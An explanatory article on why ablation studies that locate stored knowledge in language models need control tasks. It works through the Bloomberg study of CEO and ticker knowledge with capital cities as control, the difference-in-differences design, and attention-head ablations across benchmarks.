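# Control tasks in ablation studies of where language models store knowledge

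## Why does an ablation study of knowledge need control questions?

In an ablation study of knowledge, researchers switch off a small part of a trained language model, ask the model questions, and see which answers go wrong. Suppose the model could name the chief executives of large companies before the ablation but not after. The part that was switched off may have stored those names, but a damaged model can also fail for reasons unrelated to where a fact is stored. Researchers therefore add a control task, in which they ask the same damaged model questions on another subject, which it should answer as well as before.

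People want to know where knowledge is stored for practical reasons as well as from curiosity. Armengol-Estapé, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Statically Locate Knowledge in Large Language Models?*, mention deleting outdated facts or offensive language at the source, which may work better than training a model not to express them. A study that identifies the wrong units doesn't help with such deletions.

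### The parts that researchers switch off

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one by doing arithmetic with a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues worked with models that have 355 million to 176 billion weights.

Most of these weights sit in a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text. It has several attention heads. For every token, each head computes how much to draw from each earlier token, then copies over a weighted mixture of their information. In a prompt such as "The chief executive of Ford is", attention heads can carry information about Ford to the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce a name.

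The other block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the list of numbers at that position by a first weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Many researchers interpret this as a kind of memory. In this view, each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text, and the matching column of the second matrix is the value that the layer adds to the model's running computation when the key responds. Facts would then be stored mostly in the MLP layers, so researchers studying stored knowledge tend to look there first.

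Ablation means switching off chosen units of a model and measuring what changes. A unit is the smallest part that a study switches off, either one neuron (a row or column of a weight matrix) or one attention head. The simplest method is to set values to zero. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues zeroed the weights of the chosen units, while Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Competence Neurons*, zeroed activations, the numbers that neurons output while the model reads a particular text.

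Some of the harm from zeroing units comes from the zeroing itself, whatever the units held. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the rest of the network. According to *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), a zeroed attention head produces an activation that the model never encountered in training. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues suspect that zeroing many weights upsets the overall statistics of a layer and so worsens answers on unrelated subjects. Some researchers prefer mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference texts, or resample ablation, which replaces it with the value it takes on an altered prompt.

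### Three senses of "localised"

The claim that a model stores the names of chief executives in a few hundred specific units can mean three different things, and each needs different evidence.

Representational localisation means that someone can read the information, such as the name of a company's chief executive, from a particular set of units, for instance by training a small classifier on their activations. Causal localisation means that interfering with those units changes the model's answers about chief executives. Editable localisation means that someone can update the knowledge by changing only the weights in that region, say after a company appoints a new chief executive, while leaving other facts unchanged.

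Different methods of locating knowledge can identify different parts of a model. A classifier may recover a name from units that the model never uses when it answers. Experiments on editing facts have also found that the layer with the strongest causal effect is a poor predictor of the layer where editing works best. Ablation addresses causal localisation by testing whether the model, as built, needs the ablated units to answer.

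The ablated units are interesting only if losing them harms the model's recall of chief executives' names more than it harms other abilities. Switching off the whole network would also remove the names, but it would not show where they are stored. Specificity is the degree to which an ablation harms the target task (the questions about the knowledge it is meant to remove) more than it harms other tasks. A study whose only questions are about chief executives cannot measure specificity.

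### Other reasons why the names might vanish

Suppose a localisation method picks out some units as the home of chief executives' names. The method of Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, for example, looks for units whose weights most resemble the model's internal vector for the word "CEO". The researchers zero those units, ask for the heads of 500 companies, and find that accuracy has dropped steeply. The explanation they hope for is that the names were stored there. At least four others fit the same drop:

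- The whole model is damaged, and would now do badly at almost anything. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes this as "general disruption caused by removing weights".
- The model can no longer follow the question format. It might repeat the company's name, give a job title or print a full stop, and the scoring program marks all of these wrong even if the link between company and person is intact.
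- The facts are fragile. The model held the names by a thin margin, so that almost any damage tips them over first.
- The ablation hit a wider field of knowledge, such as companies in general or the names of living people, and the chief executives went down with the rest.

Clinicians face the same problem with patients. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* (Damasceno, 2010) describes someone with temporal lobe epilepsy who forgets names and messages and scores badly on tests of learning. The cause may be memory failure, but poor attention, poor visual perception or low mood would also lower these scores. The clinician therefore adds tests for those, such as repeating strings of digits to check attention.

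The equivalent check is to ask the damaged language model for the capitals of countries. If it still answers "Paris" and "Nairobi", general damage is no longer a good explanation for its failure to name chief executives. Neither is a lost ability to answer in the right format, provided that both sets of questions use a short prompt and have one proper name as the answer. If the researchers had asked about capitals by multiple choice and about chief executives by free answer, the model could still have failed on the chief executives because it had lost the ability to give free answers.

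Questions about capitals are much less useful for ruling out the other two explanations. Capitals are unrelated to business, so these questions can't show whether the ablation removed knowledge of companies in general. Researchers need questions closer to the target to test that, such as questions about companies' stock tickers. Fragility also remains possible if the model still answers the capital questions correctly, because it may store capitals more robustly than the target facts. Testing for fragility requires asking the same questions after ablating different units.

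### The four-cell design

That comparison requires another ablation. In a targeted ablation the researchers switch off the units that the localisation method picked. In a comparison ablation they switch off an equal number of other units, chosen at random or matched in some respect. Crossing the two ablations with the two tasks gives four accuracies, here with invented figures in per cent:

| | Target task (chief executives) | Control task (capitals) |
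|---|---|---|
| Targeted ablation | A = 20 | C = 90 |
| Comparison ablation | B = 85 | D = 95 |

B − A is 65 points. The two scores come from the same questions and differ only in which units were ablated, so the gap is evidence against the idea that any ablation of this size would have had the same effect. It is also some evidence against fragility, because if slight damage were enough to disrupt the names, B should be low too. Duan and colleagues made this comparison in GPT-2-XL, using sentences such as "Gary scared Anna because", which English speakers tend to continue with "he". They measured how far the model's score for the expected word exceeded its score for the alternative. The margin was 0.60 in the intact model, 0.04 after they zeroed the 50 neurons that contributed most, and 0.57 after they zeroed 50 random ones.

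A gap like that does not exclude general damage, because a targeted ablation can be far more destructive than a random one of the same size. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) reports such a case in Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small model from Google. One targeted lesion in the MLP layers cut the model's answers to less than a twentieth of their usual length and left only punctuation. Random lesions of the same size did not shorten the answers at all. A test on chief executives would have shown a huge B − A for the targeted lesion, even though the lesion had no special connection with chief executives.

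The gap C − A, which is 70 points in the table, rules out general damage and lost format as explanations. Both scores come from the same damaged model, and a model that was broadly damaged or had lost the answer format would not name nine capitals in ten. This gap alone does not rule out fragility.

The remaining comparison is D − C, the extra harm that the targeted ablation does to capitals. It estimates how much of the targeted ablation's greater force is general, and that amount ought to come off B − A. The result is the difference in differences:

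(B − A) − (D − C)

With the figures above, it is 65 − 5 = 60 points. If accuracy on capitals had also collapsed under the targeted ablation, to C = 30, the result would be 65 − 65 = 0, and it would no longer support the claim that the units are specific to chief executives, even with A and B unchanged. The same quantity can be written as (C − A) − (D − B), which is the gap between the two tasks after the targeted ablation minus the gap after the comparison ablation. The intact model's scores cancel out of both versions.

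Subtracting the harm to a control task can change a study's conclusion. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that switching off selected attention heads in GPT-2 harmed the target task more than switching off random heads did (p = 0.001). The selected heads' advantage in specificity, which is the harm to the target task minus the harm to a control task, was only suggestive (p = 0.078). In the smaller DistilGPT2, the selected heads passed both tests.

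Armengol-Estapé and colleagues do not take this last step. They use capitals as their main control and print all four accuracies, but they report only the differences B − A, C − A and D − A. Both the units and the questions change between A and D, so a reader cannot tell from D − A alone which change made the difference.

### When the subtraction works

The difference in differences is only as good as the match between its cells, and a little algebra shows where it can go wrong. Suppose that each ablation does some amount of general damage, and that a task loses points in proportion to that damage and to its own fragility. Write G for the general damage from the targeted ablation and g for that from the comparison ablation. Write F for the fragility of the target task and f for that of the control task. Let s be the points that the target task loses because the targeted units really did hold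 its knowledge. Then B − A = s + (G − g)F, while D − C = (G − g)f, and so

(B − A) − (D − C) = s + (G − g)(F − f)

Comparing target and control questions isolates the effect of removing stored knowledge exactly if the targeted and comparison ablations do equal general damage, or if the two sets of questions are equally fragile. If the targeted ablation does more general damage and the target questions are more fragile, accuracy on them falls further for that reason alone, and the extra drop can be mistaken for evidence of stored knowledge. Real accuracies fit this account less neatly because they can't go above 100 per cent or below zero, but these are still the right two conditions to worry about. Equal fragility is hard to guarantee, and Armengol-Estapé and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that control and target tasks may not be equally easy to ablate.

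### Single and double dissociation

Much of this reasoning, and some of its vocabulary, comes from the study of brain lesions. In a single dissociation, one lesion harms task X but spares task Y. A double dissociation adds a different lesion that harms Y but spares X. Damasceno credits the concept of double dissociation to the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber.

Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, note that researchers are especially confident in inferring a causal link from a double dissociation, because a single dissociation may mean only that the two tasks differ in difficulty. If one ablation removes facts about chief executives and spares facts about capitals, and another does the reverse, the results can't be explained by one set of facts always being easier to disrupt. Even a double dissociation doesn't establish that the facts are stored separately, since it can also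 emerge in distributed networks that have no separable components in any strong sense, a point that *Systemic neuropsychology* takes from older work on artificial neural networks.

### The other meaning of "control task"

The term "control task" has a different meaning in research on probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to see whether it can recover some property, such as a word's part of speech. A powerful probe may succeed by memorising words, even if the activations don't encode the property. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) therefore gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probe on those labels too. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

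On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older model, a multilayer probe scored 97.3 per cent on the real labels and 92.8 on the random ones, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2, a selectivity of 26. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still defines the term this way. Researchers hope for a low score on this kind of control task, which has no true answers and checks the probe. In an ablation study, the control questions have true answers and check the damaged model, so researchers hope the score stays high.

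## What did the study of financial knowledge find with capital cities as its control?

Armengol-Estapé and colleagues did this study at Bloomberg, the financial data company, and presented it in November 2024 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models. They wanted to know whether they could find a topic in a model's weights without running the model, much as one searches a document for a word. They used ablation to check what the search had found.

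The study used GPT-2, OPT, GPT-NeoX and Bloom. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and the other three came out in 2022, so all were already old when the study was done. They also knew rather little. Bloomberg had tested some of them the year before for *BloombergGPT* (2023), a report on its own finance model. On a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, GPT-NeoX scored 36 per cent and the largest Bloom model 39, compared with about 25 for guessing. Results from such models may not carry over to later ones that hold far more facts, but the reasoning about controls applies to models of any age.

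### Searching the weights for a word

A language model has a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's embedding. The model starts with the embeddings of the tokens in the prompt, and each layer adds another vector at every position. In GPT-2, the last step multiplies the final vector at a position by the table of embeddings, E, which gives a score for each possible next token. The vector a layer adds has the same length as an embedding, so researchers can multiply it by E too and see which tokens get the highest scores.

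In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) proposed reading all of a model's weight matrices as words. Multiplying an MLP value vector v by E gives vE, which has one score per token, and the highest-scoring tokens are the vector's reading. Keys take an extra step, because the model only compares them with the running list and never adds them to it. The exact translation of a key needs an inverse of E, but the top words from the usual inverse represented the vectors poorly, so Dar and colleagues used the transpose of E instead, which turns a key k into kE. They also split the matrices of each attention head into single rows and columns and read those as words.

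Dar and colleagues simplified the model by leaving out biases, which are constants that a layer adds, and layer normalisation, which rescales the running list. They ignored normalisation on the grounds that it changes a vector's length but not its direction. This is only roughly true, since the usual versions also multiply each number by its own learned factor.

Their evidence better supports interpreting weights as words than claims about which weights the model depends on. For example, when they trained GPT-2 further on judging film reviews, the changes in its weights translated into words that express opinions of films. This suggests that the weights near a word can be related to it. But a model might name chief executives correctly without the weights nearest to "CEO", and only an ablation can test that.

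Armengol-Estapé and colleagues turned the reading round. Dar and colleagues had started from a weight vector and listed the nearest words, whereas the Bloomberg researchers started from a word and listed the nearest weight vectors:

1. Choose a kind of weight, such as MLP keys, and look up e, the embedding of "CEO".
2. For every weight vector w of that kind, compute the cosine similarity with e, which is w·e / (|w| |e|). It is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
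3. Take the k vectors with the highest similarity.
4. Set those vectors to zero, and only now run the model on the questions.

A search of this kind needs a measure that ignores vector length, such as cosine similarity. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), which also reads MLP weights as words, reports vector lengths for Gemma-2-2B-it, a more recent Google model. Token embeddings have lengths of about 100 to 150, while MLP output vectors have lengths of about 0.5 to 2. With that gap, every weight vector is about equally far from "CEO" in Euclidean distance, and only direction distinguishes them. But cosine similarity doesn't measure how much the model uses a vector, so one it hardly uses can rank above one it uses in every sentence.

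The ablation also removes many units. OPT-6.7B has 32 layers with 16,384 MLP keys each, so ablating 2 per cent of its keys zeroes about 10,500 vectors, or some twenty for each of the 500 companies in the questions. At best, the researchers removed a region of the model that has to do with chief executives, rather than individual facts.

"CEO" may not be the right word to search for. Suppose one neuron supplies the name "Jane" when the text is about the head of Citigroup. Its key might well resemble "CEO", because it has to respond to that subject, but its value would resemble "Jane". A search for "CEO" among the values would miss this neuron and find others that make the model more likely to output "CEO". This argument is too simple for the middle layers, where a value can pass information to later layers without favouring any particular next word, but it gives some reason to expect better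 results from searching keys than values.

### Why the researchers chose capitals

The researchers asked about companies' chief executives and stock tickers, the short codes under which shares trade. They said they chose capitals as the control task because capitals have nothing to do with finance and small models do well on them.

The result is easy to interpret because the control, capital cities, comes from outside finance. If the control were also financial, such as the industry a company belongs to, a drop in accuracy on it would be ambiguous, because the two kinds of knowledge might share units.

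The second reason is practical. The researchers wanted to compare models across a five-hundredfold range of sizes, and a control task is useless in a model that fails it before the ablation. Most subjects that would challenge a model with 176 billion weights are too hard for one with 355 million. Capitals are among the few sets of facts that all of the models could be expected to know. The drawback is that such well-learned facts may survive damage that would destroy other knowledge, and this matters a good deal in the results. An appendix reports several other control tasks, but the main tables use capitals.

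### Percentages of what?

Scores in the study start near 100 per cent, even for GPT-2, but these are probably not raw accuracies. A model with 355 million weights seems unlikely to name the heads of nearly all of 500 companies, given that the much larger GPT-NeoX did badly on the same kind of question. *BloombergGPT* prints GPT-NeoX's answers when asked for the chief executives of five companies, after ten worked examples and with up to three attempts at each, and all of them are wrong. For the insurer Assicurazioni Generali, it named three different people, none of whom was the actual chief executive, Philippe Donnet. For Citigroup, it named Michael Corbat, who had left the post in 2021.

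Those five companies were meant to showcase Bloomberg's own model, so we can't use them to estimate how often GPT-NeoX fails. But they make a true starting accuracy near 100 per cent very unlikely, so the scores are probably relative to the intact model. The researchers may have kept only the questions that each model answered correctly before the ablation, or divided each score by the intact model's score. Either way, a score of 7 per cent means that the model kept about 7 per cent of its original performance.

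This scoring has the advantage of starting target and control at the same score, but it doesn't ensure that the model was equally confident in both. A model may have been very confident in "Paris" and only barely favored "Philippe Donnet", yet each counts as one correct answer at the start. The number of questions behind each percentage may also differ a lot between models, because a weak model starts with fewer correct answers.

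### Three ablations in the four-cell design

The table below applies the previous section's design to three of the study's ablations. A and B are the scores on chief executives after the targeted and comparison ablations, and C and D are the corresponding scores on capitals. The comparison ablation zeroed randomly chosen vectors of the same kind. The researchers measured the four scores, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

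| Model and ablated units | A | B | C | D | B − A | D − C | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, 2% of MLP keys | 7.23 | 86.63 | 100.00 | 98.09 | 79.40 | −1.91 | 81.31 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B, 2% of MLP keys | 13.60 | 75.88 | 70.78 | 96.01 | 62.28 | 25.23 | 37.05 |
| OPT-6.7B, 1% of MLP values | 0.00 | 89.73 | 3.11 | 99.02 | 89.73 | 95.91 | −6.18 |

Ablating keys in OPT-6.7B gave a very clean result. The model lost nearly all its answers about chief executives but still answered every capital question it had answered before. It scored 1.91 points higher on capitals than after the random ablation, but that difference means little. There are only about 200 countries to ask about, so it amounts to at most four questions, and the score after a random ablation also depends on which units were picked. Neither the small number of questions nor the random choice of units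 comes close to explaining the 81-point effect on chief executives.

In GPT-NeoX-20B, the same procedure removed knowledge of most of the chief executives and more than a quarter of the capitals. Performance on the target task dropped 62 points relative to the random ablation, but subtracting the extra harm to capitals leaves 37 points, so the target task alone could make the ablation look more successful than it was. The result may be messier because GPT-NeoX-20B has separate embedding tables for reading and predicting tokens, which gives "CEO" two vectors and makes the search less well defined.

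The ablation of values in OPT-6.7B shows why a control is needed. Judged by chief executives alone, it was the most successful of the three. The model named none of them correctly, even though only half as large a share of vectors was ablated, and the gap to the random ablation was almost 90 points. But the model also retained only 3 per cent of the capitals, so the ablation had wrecked it as a whole, and the difference in differences is slightly negative.

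The choice of which difference to report matters here too. D − A is 91 points for the keys of OPT-6.7B, 82 for the keys of GPT-NeoX-20B, and 99 for the values of OPT-6.7B, where the ablation destroyed the model. Ranking the ablations by D − A would therefore put the worst one first. The study also reports C − A, which shows the problem, since it is 93 points for the keys of OPT-6.7B and only 3 for the values.

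### Chief executives are easier to knock out

The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks may differ in fragility, and the random ablations give a rough idea of how much. If the intact models scored exactly 100 on both tasks, zeroing a random 2 per cent of the keys of OPT-6.7B lowered its score by 13.4 points on chief executives and 1.9 on capitals, a ratio of seven to one. In GPT-NeoX-20B the losses were 24.1 and 4.0 points, or six to one. For random values in OPT-6.7B they were 10.3 and 1.0, or ten to one. None of these units had any known connection with chief executives, yet scores on chief executives fell far more than scores on capitals in all three cases.

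In GPT-NeoX-20B, the targeted ablation lowered the score on capitals by 29 points. If general damage lowers the score on chief executives six times as much, it would have lowered that score by about 175 points, which is more than the model's entire score. General damage could therefore explain the whole collapse, without any removal of stored knowledge. The 37 points in the table could be the spurious gap described by the algebra in the previous section.

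The targeted ablation also hurt accuracy on chief executives more than on capitals when the results are expressed as odds. GPT-NeoX-20B got about 3.1 chief executives right for each one wrong after the random ablation, but only 0.16 after the targeted one, a twentyfold fall. For capitals the odds fell tenfold, from 24 to 2.4, so the fall was about twice as large for chief executives. That difference may be real, but it's a much weaker effect than the drop in accuracy on chief executives from 76 per cent to 14 suggests.

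The result for keys in OPT-6.7B holds up under the same test. The targeted ablation caused no loss on capitals, so multiplying that loss by seven still predicts no loss on chief executives, yet the model lost 93 points on them. The ablation may well have weakened the model's knowledge of capitals without changing any answers, so the general damage need not have been zero. But the random ablation made a few answers about capitals wrong and still left 87 per cent of the chief executives intact. For general damage to explain the targeted result, it would have to remove nearly every name while harming capitals less than the random ablation did. That seems far-fetched if the tasks differ only in how easily they break. The targeted ablation may still have removed knowledge of companies in general, which the capitals task can't rule out.

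### Why did zeroing values do so much harm?

The two ablations of OPT-6.7B, zeroing a neuron's key and zeroing its value, have nearly the same effect. Zeroing the key stops the neuron from responding to the text, so the layer adds none of the neuron's value, or at most a constant amount of it because of the bias. Zeroing the value removes what the neuron would add.

So the contrast must come mainly from which neurons the two searches picked. Removing 2 per cent of the neurons by their keys left performance on capitals unchanged, while removing 1 per cent by their values ruined the model. The neurons picked by their values must have included some that OPT-6.7B needs for almost everything. The difference is a little surprising, because Dar and colleagues found that keys and their matching values tend to be similar when read as words, so one would expect some overlap between the neurons with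 keys nearest to "CEO" and those with values nearest to "CEO".

One guess is that the search found vectors that are close to every word. Embeddings in language models often share a common direction, and a value that points along it would be highly similar to both "CEO" and "giraffe". If the model relies on such values to keep its running list of numbers in a normal range, zeroing them would upset every answer. This would fit the researchers' own suspicion that zeroing many weights disturbs the overall statistics of a layer. An easy test would be to zero the values nearest to "giraffe" and see whether the model again fails to name chief executives and capitals. If it does, the original harm had nothing to do with business.

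### Tickers and attention

The researchers ran the same kind of test on stock tickers, with capital cities as the control. When they ablated GPT-2's attention weights by zeroing 1 per cent of the vectors, the model kept 47.30 per cent on tickers but only 12.80 per cent on capitals. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, since the supposedly unrelated task did much worse than the target.

The ablation removed half of the ticker answers, but it harmed capitals more than tickers (C − A is −34.5 points). The difference in differences could be positive, as the claim requires, only if a random ablation of GPT-2 harmed capitals more than tickers by an even larger margin. There is no reason to expect this, because random ablations of MLP weights harmed capitals very little in the other models.

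A likely explanation is that questions about tickers and capitals both depend on attention heads to carry information to the end of the prompt. Disrupting those heads ruins performance on both, even if the MLP layers still store the facts. Tickers may have held up better because they often abbreviate the company's name, so a model can get some of them right from the letters alone, whereas the name Kenya doesn't help it guess Nairobi. If so, capitals were the more fragile task here, although they were by far the sturdier one in the comparison with chief executives. A control task's fragility depends on which part of the model researchers damage, so they can't measure it once and then correct for it.

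### Toxic language, with Wikipedia as the control

The study's other case was toxic language. The researchers wanted to reduce offensive output by finding and zeroing the weights behind it. As a control, they measured how well the ablated model still predicted ordinary text from Wikipedia. Questions about capitals would be an odd control, since the target is a manner of writing rather than a set of facts.

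The measure is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the actual next token a probability of one in ten, as a geometric average. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the ablation raised perplexity on Wikipedia from 11.19 to 15.07, so the average probability fell from about 9 per cent to under 7. That damage is noticeable, but the model could still predict ordinary prose. In OPT-6.7B, perplexity rose from 8.62 to 64.12, and the average probability fell from nearly 12 per cent to less than 2. The ablated OPT-6.7B was far worse at predicting Wikipedia than the intact 1.3-billion-weight model.

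A control matters even more for toxicity than for chief executives, because damage alone can look like the desired result. A model that produces incoherent text will probably produce fewer insults. If someone measured only how offensive OPT-6.7B's output was after the ablation, a drop could mean that the researchers had removed toxic language or most of the model's command of English, and the second explanation is hard to dismiss with a perplexity of 64.

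Perplexity on Wikipedia reveals mild damage that a list of capitals can miss, because every token counts and the score has no ceiling just above where the intact model starts. Accuracy on a set of well-known facts can stay at 100 per cent while the model assigns steadily less probability to the right answers. But Wikipedia is formal and polite, so an ablation that removed slang, jokes and casual conversation along with the insults might hardly affect perplexity on it. The researchers would need a second control, such as friendly messages from an internet forum, to notice that loss.

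## How much does the result change when the control task changes?

The cleanest result in the Bloomberg study, for OPT-6.7B, had capital cities as its only control. In an appendix, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues checked how much such results depended on that choice. They asked ablated versions of GPT-2 and four OPT models with up to 6.7 billion weights about stock tickers, the writers of best-selling novels and the directors of films, as well as capital cities. They show most of these results as graphs and quote only rounded figures, so differences of a few points mean little.

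### Four controls for one ablation

After the researchers zeroed the 2 per cent of MLP keys nearest to "CEO", accuracy on chief executives fell by about 80 to 90 points in most of these models and by about 60 in GPT-2. Accuracy on capitals, one of the four control tasks, fell by about 10 points at most. But the average fall across all four was 30 to 40 points, and accuracy on stock tickers, the worst-affected control task, fell by about 50.

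The table below shows how the apparent specificity changes with the control task. It covers the four OPT models, whose scores on chief executives fell by an average of 87 points, with the intact models' scores set to 100. The capitals row uses the study's exact scores, and the other two rows rely partly on its rounded scores. The last column is the difference in differences.

| Control task | Fall on the control | Fall on chief executives minus fall on the control | Difference in differences |
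|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 2 | 85 | 73 |
| Average of four tasks | about 35 | about 52 | about 43 |
| Stock tickers | about 50 | about 37 | about 25 |

With tickers as the control, specificity falls by about two-thirds, from 73 points to 25, although the ablation and the target questions are unchanged. The researchers point out that even the worst control fell less than the target and conclude that their method still works. That seems fair, but the smaller effect supports a much weaker claim.

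Zeroing a random 2 per cent of keys lowered the OPT models' scores by about 2 points on tickers and 3 on capitals, which suggests that the two tasks are about equally sturdy. Yet the ablation aimed at "CEO" lowered their scores by 50 points on tickers and 2 on capitals. It must have damaged something that the ticker questions depend on and the capital questions don't. Knowledge of companies is the obvious candidate, since a model has to recognise Citigroup before it can give either its ticker or its chief executive.

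The drops on the author and director tasks are harder to explain. For the average over four tasks to reach 30 to 40 points, these two must have lost roughly 40 points each, and neither has anything to do with companies. Their answers are people's names, as in the chief executive task, so the ablation may have disrupted the recall of names. They also lose 8 to 10 points after a random ablation, more than capitals do, so general damage could contribute. Capitals are the exception among the four controls, and their results alone would make the ablation look far more selective than the other three tasks suggest.

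### Turning the target into the control

The result is less clear when tickers are the target. Ablating 2 per cent of keys to target tickers lowered accuracy on them by 69 to 79 points in the four OPT models. Accuracy on capitals fell by about 15 points across the smaller models as a group, so the ablation was quite specific when judged against that control. But accuracy on chief executives fell by about 70 points. Judged against that control, the ablation removed knowledge about companies and was barely specific to tickers.

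It helps to put the two ablations side by side. These are the falls in points, again averaged over the OPT models where the study gives exact scores:

| | Fall on chief executives | Fall on tickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation aimed at chief executives | 87 | about 50 |
| Ablation aimed at tickers | about 70 | 76 |

In the bottom row, the ablation aimed at tickers lowered scores on tickers only about 6 points more than scores on chief executives. This gap understates how selectively the ablation affects tickers, because even a random ablation lowered the models' scores by 14 points on chief executives, compared with 2 on tickers.

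Comparing the two figures within a column avoids this problem. Both come from the same questions, so a difference in fragility between the tasks can't produce the gap between them. Accuracy on chief executives fell 17 points further after the ablation aimed at them than after the one aimed at tickers. For tickers, the ablation aimed at them lowered accuracy about 26 points more than the other did.

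One ablation might still do more general damage than the other, and scores on capitals give a rough check. In the OPT models, the ablation aimed at tickers lowered those scores by 9 points, and the one aimed at chief executives lowered them by only 2. If general damage affects tickers as much as capitals, it might explain about 7 points of the 26-point gap on tickers. It can't explain the 17-point gap on chief executives, because the ablation aimed at chief executives did more harm there but less harm to capitals.

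Each ablation probably removed something particular to its own target and much that the two tasks share. The searches may also have picked some of the same vectors, and counting the shared vectors would show how much of the damage common to both tasks comes from the method. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues saw similar behaviour between authors and directors, and interpreted both pairs as signs that some tasks are more closely related than others.

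Even a control with the same name can differ between comparisons. In the results for chief executives, the 66-billion-weight OPT model scored 81.82 on capitals after a random ablation of only 0.1 per cent of its keys. In the results for tickers, it scored 99.05 after the same kind of ablation. The lower score equals nine elevenths, and another score in the same series, 72.73, equals eight elevenths. The control for chief executives may therefore have contained only eleven questions for that model, so that each wrong answer would lower the score by about 9 points.

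### One attention head, several verdicts

Controls other than capitals can also miss heavy damage. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that a model needs for a particular skill, such as mathematics or programming. They studied skills rather than stored facts, but the logic of the control is the same.

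To avoid testing more than a thousand heads one by one, the researchers zeroed the outputs of a different small set of heads in each of 100 or more runs. They recorded the model's accuracy each time and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed. This works if only a few heads matter for a skill and their effects roughly add up. They then zeroed the five most important heads and tested the model on other tasks.

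Some heads turned up for several skills, and Bair and colleagues call these universal heads. They removed each one separately and ran thirteen tests on the damaged model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on six of those tests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, HumanEval requires writing short programs, and HellaSwag requires choosing the continuation of a text that makes sense. ARC Challenge contains science questions, MMLU covers school and professional subjects, and the WMDP questions used here cover hazardous knowledge in biology. The last row comes from a separate experiment on heads that matter for multiple-choice exams.

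| Model and head | GSM8K | HumanEval | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, L1H31 | −77.2 | −68.3 | −47.8 | −32.8 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, L1H29 | −77.3 | −68.3 | −49.3 | −32.4 | −44.8 | −47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, L0H14 | −1.3 | −0.6 | −1.5 | +0.4 | −36.7 | −41.1 |

Removing L1H31, a head in one of the earliest layers of Llama-3.1-8B, lowered accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems from 78.5 per cent to 1.3, but accuracy on the MMLU exam only went from 68.0 to 67.8. Without the head, the model also could not solve any of the programming problems, and its score on HellaSwag fell to 31.5 per cent, where guessing gives 25. A study with MMLU as its only control would have missed these other losses and, by the usual reasoning, treated L1H31 as a clear example of a head for arithmetic.

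Llama-3.1-8B does seem to have heads for arithmetic. Zeroing the five heads that the method found with GSM8K lowered accuracy by 40.6 points on that test and 60.2 points on a separate arithmetic test, but by less than 1 point on HellaSwag. Earlier research had already found that one of the five tends to attend to the first number in a sum and another to the second. MMLU accuracy barely changes whether researchers remove these heads or L1H31, so they can't use it to tell a loss of arithmetic from the collapse of most of what the model can do. They can use HellaSwag, because accuracy on it falls much more when they remove L1H31.

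MMLU has the opposite role in the last row. Removing L0H14 from the smaller Llama-3.2-3B lowered its score in hazardous biology by 41.1 points and barely changed its scores in mathematics, programming, HellaSwag and ARC Challenge. But accuracy on MMLU, which covers subjects such as law and history, also fell to about the level of guessing. Bair and colleagues conclude that the head serves a type of question, which they call knowledge-based multiple choice. With only the other four tasks as controls, someone might have concluded that this single head held the model's dangerous knowledge of biology.

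The type of question may explain L1H31 too. The tests that were barely affected by its removal include MMLU and all three parts of WMDP, the same group whose scores collapsed without L0H14 in the smaller model. ARC Challenge is also multiple choice, but its scores changed like those of the other tests in both cases. In the usual test software, a model answers MMLU and WMDP by choosing a letter, whereas for ARC Challenge the software compares how probable the model finds the text of each answer. Perhaps L1H31 matters little for choosing a letter but a great deal for everything else. Asking the MMLU questions without letters would be an easy way to test this guess.

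Averaging several controls gives some protection against missing damage. Ablating L1H31 lowered the average of HellaSwag, ARC Challenge, MMLU and a test of yes-or-no questions by 25.8 points. But an average can also hide damage to a single task. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, zeroing heads for programming lowered that average by only 3.7 points, with HellaSwag falling by 9.1 points and MMLU by 0.6. The average doesn't show this roughly fifteenfold difference, which might be a clue to what the heads do.

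### Testing every ablation on every task

Instead of fixing one task as the target and another as the control, researchers can run a separate ablation for each kind of knowledge and test every ablated model on every task. The results form a matrix with one row for each ablation and one column for each task. The diagonal cells show how much each ablation harmed performance on its target task, and the other cells serve as controls.

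Dai, Dong and colleagues tried an early, simpler version in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022). They erased whole relations, such as people's places of birth, from BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. For each relation, they zeroed the neurons that contributed most to its facts, then measured perplexity on that relation and on all the others together. Perplexity rose much more on the erased relation. But pooling the others into one figure could hide an almost equal rise on a closely related one, such as people's citizenship when place of birth is erased, which a full matrix would show.

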